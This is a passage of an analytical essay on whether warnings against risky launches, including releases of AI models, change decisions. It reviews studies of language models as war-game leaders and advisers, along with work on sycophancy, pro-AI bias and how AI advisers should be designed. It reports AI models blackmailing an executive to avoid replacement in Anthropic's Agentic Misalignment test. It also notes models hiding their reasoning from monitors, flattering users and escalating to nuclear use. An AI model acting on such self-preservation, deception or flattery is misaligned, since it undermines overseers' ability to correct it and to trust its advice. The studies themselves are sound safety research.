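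Timing does not explain which warnings in the table changed the decision. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management six months before the Challenger launch that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe, and Axon's board studied its drone for more than a year. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 gave their warning after OpenAI had trained the model and chosen a month for its release. But the table may understate the value of early advice, because when an adviser persuades a team to drop an idea in its first week, there is no cancelled launch for journalists to report.

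At least two of the decisions that went wrong had an easy alternative. OpenAI could have kept the previous version of GPT-4o, which it restored within days, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Mulloy's question about April suggests why NASA was reluctant to delay. If he accepted the engineers' reason for postponing one launch, he would have to postpone every launch below 53°F. An adviser may therefore do better to ask for an immediate hold first and treat any permanent rule as a separate question. OpenAI could similarly hold GPT-6.1 without promising anything about later models.

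Companies held back while under considerable outside attention. In the week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, OpenAI had disclosed more incidents involving its agents and paused some of its training. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, but he made the request public on the day of the announcement, probably too late to influence the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the announcement also came just before the company's developer conference. Having nothing new to show there would be awkward, so outside attention may have created pressure both to release the model and to hold it back.

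Public attention can push decision-makers towards going ahead. The schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe was on Challenger's crew, and the public was waiting to see her fly. At the FDA, Zhang and colleagues found no link between media coverage and how often the agency disagreed with its advisory committees. But all those committees normally meet in public, so the study's finding is weak evidence about warnings that would otherwise stay secret.

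In two of the decisions in the table that went ahead, someone between the advisers and the final decision-maker changed the advice. Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation, and NASA's most senior officials never learned of the original. At Google, according to the Times, a director removed the recommendation from the document. An FDA committee's vote, by contrast, reaches the agency and the public unchanged. But even an unaltered warning can fail to change the decision. In 2025, OpenAI knew what its expert testers thought of the GPT-4o update and released it anyway.

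Rules about who approves a decision can let warnings affect it more directly. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs call for written dissents, in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong, and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would also seek approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management.

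### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Only one of the four AI releases, GPT-6.1, was a clear success, so anything distinctive about it will seem to explain that success, including details that made no difference. Suppose someone tests six conditions that have nothing to do with the outcome, each with a 50 per cent chance of being present in any given release. Each condition has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and there is a 32 per cent chance that at least one of the six will.

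The conditions also occurred together. By late September OpenAI had poor test results, a recent model already on sale, a training pause and a great deal of public attention. We cannot tell whether the company would still have held back if one of these had been absent. Researchers can make some statistical comparisons across the FDA's hundreds of votes, but they still cannot tell what the agency would have done without a committee.

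People also judge the warnings by what happened later. Use of the products showed that Boisjoly and the GPT-4o testers were right, but nobody can check the warning about GPT-6.1 in the same way.

Finally, public cases, including those in the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, leave out many of the warnings that managers acted on. If an executive listens to a tester and quietly moves a launch by two weeks, neither has much reason to call a reporter. Suppose executives follow 60 of 100 warnings, and journalists learn of 3 of those and 20 of the 40 they reject. The public would see advisers succeed in 3 of the 23 known cases, or 13 per cent, when the true figure was 60 per cent.

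Companies can bias the record in the other direction by publicising the holds that make them look responsible. The public knows about Anthropic's early delay of Claude mainly because Amodei later described it. Publishing an annual count of all recommendations to hold, and of how many the company followed, would correct both errors without revealing anything about the models. The FDA's critics can make their case largely because the agency publishes advisory votes even when it does not follow them.

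## AI systems as advisers against escalation

An AI system that recommends holding back has no salary, shares or career to lose, so it should be free of the fear that keeps some employees quiet. But it is easier to silence than an employee, because its developer can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a more agreeable model, and it cannot resign in protest. Its advice depends on how the developer trained it and how the decision-maker words the question. Researchers have measured these effects mainly in simulated wars and investment decisions, which they can repeat hundreds of times, rather than in decisions about releasing AI.

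### Models in command

The best-known early experiment put language models in charge of countries instead of asking them for advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), in each simulation one model played the leaders of all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times from each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

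All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the models still chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Developers have long since replaced all five, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

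In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, so each model took a leader's role 14 times. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

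| Highest level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations, or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and each time GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less drastic. The second row may also overstate how often models fired tactical weapons. Payne's scale puts a strategic threat above tactical use, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would apparently count as having passed the tactical level.

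The models never chose the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, at about 7 per cent of choices. Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its own level of escalation only a quarter of the time.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models in Payne's study threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. In Payne's results, both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, but signalling also includes alerts and shows of force.

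GPT-5.2 escalated much more often when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 appearances and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all 8 appearances and won three-quarters of its games against them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else about those crises may have contributed. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look far more cautious than it proved to be. A company that wants a model's advice on a release should test the model both with and without a rival's launch date in the prompt.

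Some of the aggression came from the roles. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and the models played to win. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, question how much such results reveal about the models themselves. In their own war game, two AI players with nuclear weapons and a border dispute kept finding ways out of the crisis until League and Dawson instructed one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran the game only a few times, but their result suggests a user can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one by changing its goal.

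### Models asked for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers rather than leaders, asking them to recommend what a named country should do. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and wars and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The models chose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording and gave each model every version five times, producing 380,560 responses.

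In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended a strike in fewer than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. As a leader, it reached at least the tactical level in 64 per cent of its appearances, but as an adviser it hardly ever recommended a strike. Part of the gap exists because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of games that long, which is still far below 64 per cent.

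Models may be more careful as advisers, but the two studies can't establish this because they differ in other ways too. Payne's models faced an opponent, remembered earlier turns and had a contest to win. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to give the same model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as the leader's adviser.

Restraint is not always good advice, either. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with the models' choices and did not give the scenarios to human experts. They cite an earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The fixed list of actions may also have made some models look less cooperative than they were. GLM-4.7 declined to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers about arms control. But when the researchers added "None of the above" as an option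 and reran a small sample, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, proposing conditional cooperation each time.

The models' answers also varied between runs. Models asked the same crisis question five times gave the same recommendation in every run for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice on crises but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

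### Small changes to the question

Given the same crisis, the models recommended a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, since some countries threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But an official who uses such a model should know that the country's name can affect the advice more than the wording of the danger does.

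Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek recommended nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models did not change significantly. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

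If wording can make a model more aggressive, it can also make one more restrained. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario of the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They also lowered the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. They ran each version ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

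| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.4 | |
| A short summary of research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to balance goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.6 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |

The model took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs without changes, and none when it was instructed to think about de-escalation. The research summary had little effect, so asking the model to think about an idea seems to have worked better than giving it information.

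Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. They gave the 50-word instruction favouring restraint to all eight countries, whereas a real government controls only its own adviser and may face an opponent whose adviser has no such instruction. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so they cannot say how much restraint hindered them. Anyone who can add such an instruction can also delete it or add one against restraint. In a company, the person who writes the adviser's instructions can influence its advice, much as the director who edited the Google reviewers' document about Bard could influence theirs.

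### How sure a model needs to be

An adviser also needs to recognise when its own judgement is not good enough. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examines when models act on a prediction and when they "escalate", which here means handing the decision to a person. The models predicted everyday outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan.

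The right rule for when a model should act and when it should ask a person resembles the one for deciding when to hold a model. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, acting is better on average only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Few of the models came close to a sensible rule by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask at an accuracy of about 54 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91 per cent. Size and design did not predict which models would be cautious. A company that picks an AI adviser therefore also picks its threshold for acting, often without knowing what it is.

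Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and situation tested. Telling a model how serious each error would be did not always help. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62 per cent of the time at first and 64 per cent when given this information. It reached 79 per cent only when it could also reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini improved from 65 to 87 per cent with both changes.

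Further training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen to calculate the expected cost of acting, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on questions about films, which it had not trained on. But the question included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that number, the model's success rate fell to about 84 per cent. Nobody can give an adviser such a number for a new AI system that may be hiding its reasoning, so the method would help least with decisions where mistakes are most serious.

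### Putting more money into a failing division

A model might recommend restraint in a war and still help an executive keep funding a failed project. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a standard experiment on escalation of commitment. In the experiment, a company has invested in one of its two divisions, with good or bad results, and now has more money to divide between them. People usually put more into a failing division when they made the first investment themselves.

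| Role of the model | Situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Its own first choice had failed | Gave that division 23% of the new money |
| Investor | A predecessor's choice had failed | Gave that division 26% |
| Adviser | An executive wanted to reinvest after bad results | Agreed in 0 of 500 cases |
| Adviser | An executive wanted to reinvest after good results | Agreed in 28 of 500 |
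| Adviser | An executive wanted to switch after bad results | Agreed in 63 of 500 |
| Adviser | An executive wanted to switch after good results | Agreed in 429 of 500 |
| Two models, one in charge | The first choice had failed | Escalated in 115 of 249 |
| Two models with equal authority | The first choice had failed | Escalated in 249 of 251 |
| Executive with a personal stake | A division it had long championed was declining | Gave that division 69% of the money |

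As an investor, the model gave a failing division slightly less money when it had made the original decision itself, whereas people usually give more. When the first investment had succeeded, the model gave the same division about 72 per cent of the new money.

As an adviser, the model supported reinvestment in only 28 of 1,000 cases, which looks excellent for a role that is supposed to resist sunk costs. Barkett and colleagues report that it "supported escalation" in 26 per cent of all 2,000 cases, but that figure includes the 492 times it agreed to move money away from the original division.

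The other advisory cases make it less impressive. After bad results, the model rejected reinvestment every time, but it also rejected 87 per cent of plans to switch. Suppose that reinvesting is the bad plan and switching the good one, and that an executive thinks a proposed plan is equally likely to be either. An objection from this adviser would raise the chance that the plan is bad from 50 to only 53 per cent. Like the cautious adviser in the earlier example, the model objected too often for its objections to be very informative. After good results, it opposed reinvesting in the successful division, although it had put most of the money there when it was the investor. The model may have been reacting to how the executive presented the plan rather than to the prospects of the two divisions.

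Giving the model colleagues or a personal stake changed the result most. When there were two models, they exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated 46 per cent of the time when one was in charge and the other only advised, compared with 99 per cent when they decided as equals. The second model did not act as a check on the first, perhaps because two copies of one model share the same tendencies and so rarely disagree. The size of the effect is doubtful because the paper gives one division's average share of the money as 46 per cent in one condition, 99 per cent in the other and 49 per cent overall, and two groups of almost equal size cannot produce that average.

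In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over two decades and held stock options that depended on it. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave that division at least 60 per cent of the money in 97 per cent of 2,000 trials. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split rather than with the same decision without the personal details, so they cannot say which detail mattered. The instructions also told the model to think about its legacy, which encourages it to behave as such an executive would.

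All four studies used the same model, released in April 2025, but they still give companies a practical reason to keep an AI adviser's role plain. A prompt that describes the model as a loyal member of the launch team whose bonus depends on the release may make its advice unreliable, as loyalty and financial stakes do with human advisers.

### Whether people follow the advice

Even a well-designed AI adviser is useful only if people give its advice the right weight. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

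Cadets changed their answer almost as often after advice from a human (6.1 per cent of the time) as after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent). A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, switched nearly twice as often as the cadets. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the comparison group, but the gap between the groups is similar.

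Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training gave the cadets better-calibrated trust in AI. But the cadets were also better at the task, so they had less reason to change their minds. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent in the other group, which is hardly better than guessing.

Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6 per cent of the time when told it was still being tested. In the experiment, this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though giving weight to such claims is sensible if they are true. A developer that describes its AI adviser as thoroughly tested could gain influence over a decision whether or not the adviser deserves it.

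The cadets were future officers rather than officials, and telling two kinds of aircraft apart is much simpler than deciding whether to use force. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a crisis simulation that came closer to that decision. The simulation put participants in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The thesis reports that both people and language models relied too much on an AI system's advice.

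People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

None of these advisers had the job of objecting. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave a language model that job in groups of people who already had a recommendation from another AI system. They tried four versions, in which the model challenged either the AI recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and either joined the conversation or only posted its objections.

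The groups showed signs of relying on the AI recommendation more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged it. People also rated devil's advocates that could converse as more collaborative and of higher quality, and the objections usually did not make the work feel much harder. These results are encouraging for a company whose staff use AI to assess a release, since a second model could challenge the first one's conclusions. But Chiang and colleagues compared machine critics only with each other, not with a person making the same argument, so their results do not show whether people discount a machine told to object.

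Experiments with human devil's advocates give some reason to expect that groups would discount objections from a model assigned to dissent. Members know that the model would have argued the other side if instructed to. A group could instead ask a model for its own assessment, without assigning it a side, and tell members that it had done so. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes another approach, in which a language model voices the objections of members in the minority without revealing who they are. The objections are then ones that members actually hold. This might help a junior safety researcher who feared dismissal, although in a small team colleagues could often guess who had objected.

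### Flattery and the developer's interests

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, but other models flattered users too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

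The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. An executive who chooses an AI adviser by how helpful it feels may therefore choose one that seldom disagrees. But models do not always flatter, and the adviser in the investment experiment rejected most of the executive's plans. A company has to test the model it intends to use for flattery, on the kind of decision it has to make.

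A model may also favour AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when people asked for advice on a range of subjects. Proprietary models, which companies sell without publishing their weights, did so almost every time. Some of those recommendations may be sound, since AI has been a good field to work or invest in. But if a model overrates AI as a career or investment, a company should at least check whether it also overrates the benefits of releasing an AI system.

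Loyalty to the developer is a separate problem. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested models from five companies for manipulative behaviour and found that some favoured their own developer's products. Comparing chatbots is very different from judging whether one is safe, and a model could praise its developer's products in general but still report a specific fault. The result matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and a small bias could decide the recommendation.

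### A model that advises on its own release

Asking a model whether it is safe to release makes it the judge in its own case, a role a company would not give an employee. A company may still be tempted to ask its most capable model, because the model has expertise in the field, reads quickly and costs little to consult. The model may also be biased. A preference for AI or for the developer's products would make it more likely to approve any release, while a tendency to avoid being replaced would make it more likely to approve its own release and object to its successor's.

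Anthropic tested a dramatic form of the second tendency in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment does not measure how often a model would slant a safety review, but it does make it unwise to assume that a model will be neutral about its own replacement.

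Even a model without these tendencies may be a poor judge of itself. If it learned in training to hide its reasoning from monitors, as Mills's sources describe, the same training also shaped its advice. Consulting an older model instead would not entirely solve the problem, because developers often use one model to help train or test the next, and the two may miss the same dangers.

By Calvert's argument, a recommendation to hold a release carries extra weight if it comes from a model that usually favours AI and its developer's products. This applies only if nobody has told the model to look for reasons to object and the company knows how often the model objects to systems that prove safe. The company could measure this by giving the model records of past releases with the outcomes removed, though the model may have learned some of those outcomes in training.

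In the meantime, the model is most useful when it offers something people can check, such as a test that would expose a dangerous behaviour or the weakest claim in a safety case. If staff run the test and the system fails, they don't need to trust the model's motives, as they would if it had merely approved the release.

### Designing an AI adviser

A company can reduce flattery by asking a model for advice before telling it what the decision-maker wants. Barkett and colleagues always told the adviser the executive's plan, so their results don't show how much difference this would make. A company can also test a model for flattery in a way that is impossible with a human adviser. It can ask the model the same question in two separate conversations, saying in one that the chief executive favours the release and in the other that the chief executive wants to wait. If the recommendation changes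 with the chief executive's opinion, the company should not rely on it.

It also matters whether the decision-maker forms a view before or after hearing the AI's advice. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, and few then changed it. The experiment did not test the opposite order. Seeing the advice first might have led people to follow more of it, including bad advice. A reasonable compromise is for the decision-maker to record a private estimate of the danger before the AI adviser reports and announce a decision only afterward.

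Consulting models from different developers could bring in more opinions and weaken any one company's influence. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of advice. But no pair differed significantly on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, because every model almost always answered no. Models can agree because the case is clear or because they learned the same answer, and it is impossible to tell which from their agreement alone.

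The company should collect each model's recommendation separately before letting the models exchange arguments. In the investment experiment, two copies of one model that decided as equals almost always put more money into the failing choice. Models from different companies might correct each other better, but the experiment did not test this. A developer might hesitate to show its unreleased system to a competitor's model, but an embedded assessor could run the other companies' models in the developer's offices if those companies agreed.

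**Records of the advice** are more important for a model than for a person, because a decision-maker can keep asking a model until it gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a hold in 80 per cent of runs, an executive who asks up to five times, stopping at the first approval, has a 67 per cent chance of getting one. Anyone who saw only the final answer would think the model had approved the release. The record should therefore include every run, the full instructions, the version of the model and any change to its settings.

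Jensen and colleagues published their scenarios, prompts and answers, which shows that such a record is practical, though their material contained no trade secrets. A company could publish the number of runs, the share that produced a recommendation to hold and the reasons given, and let an outside assessor inspect the rest. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can stop once they get the answer they want.

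Finally, **a named person should have to answer the objection**. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best ways to reduce over-reliance on machines make people think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Simple explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. The executive should state in writing which of the model's claims staff checked, what they found and why the release should go ahead or wait. Ticking a box to confirm that they have read the AI's report would do little.

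The executive should also have to give reasons for following a recommendation to release. Otherwise rejecting one would take more work than following it, and the company would have created new pressure to release. A written answer also gives employees who share the model's concern something specific to dispute. They can point out problems the model cannot, such as a failed test missing from the executive's summary, and can keep doing so after the company has switched the model off.
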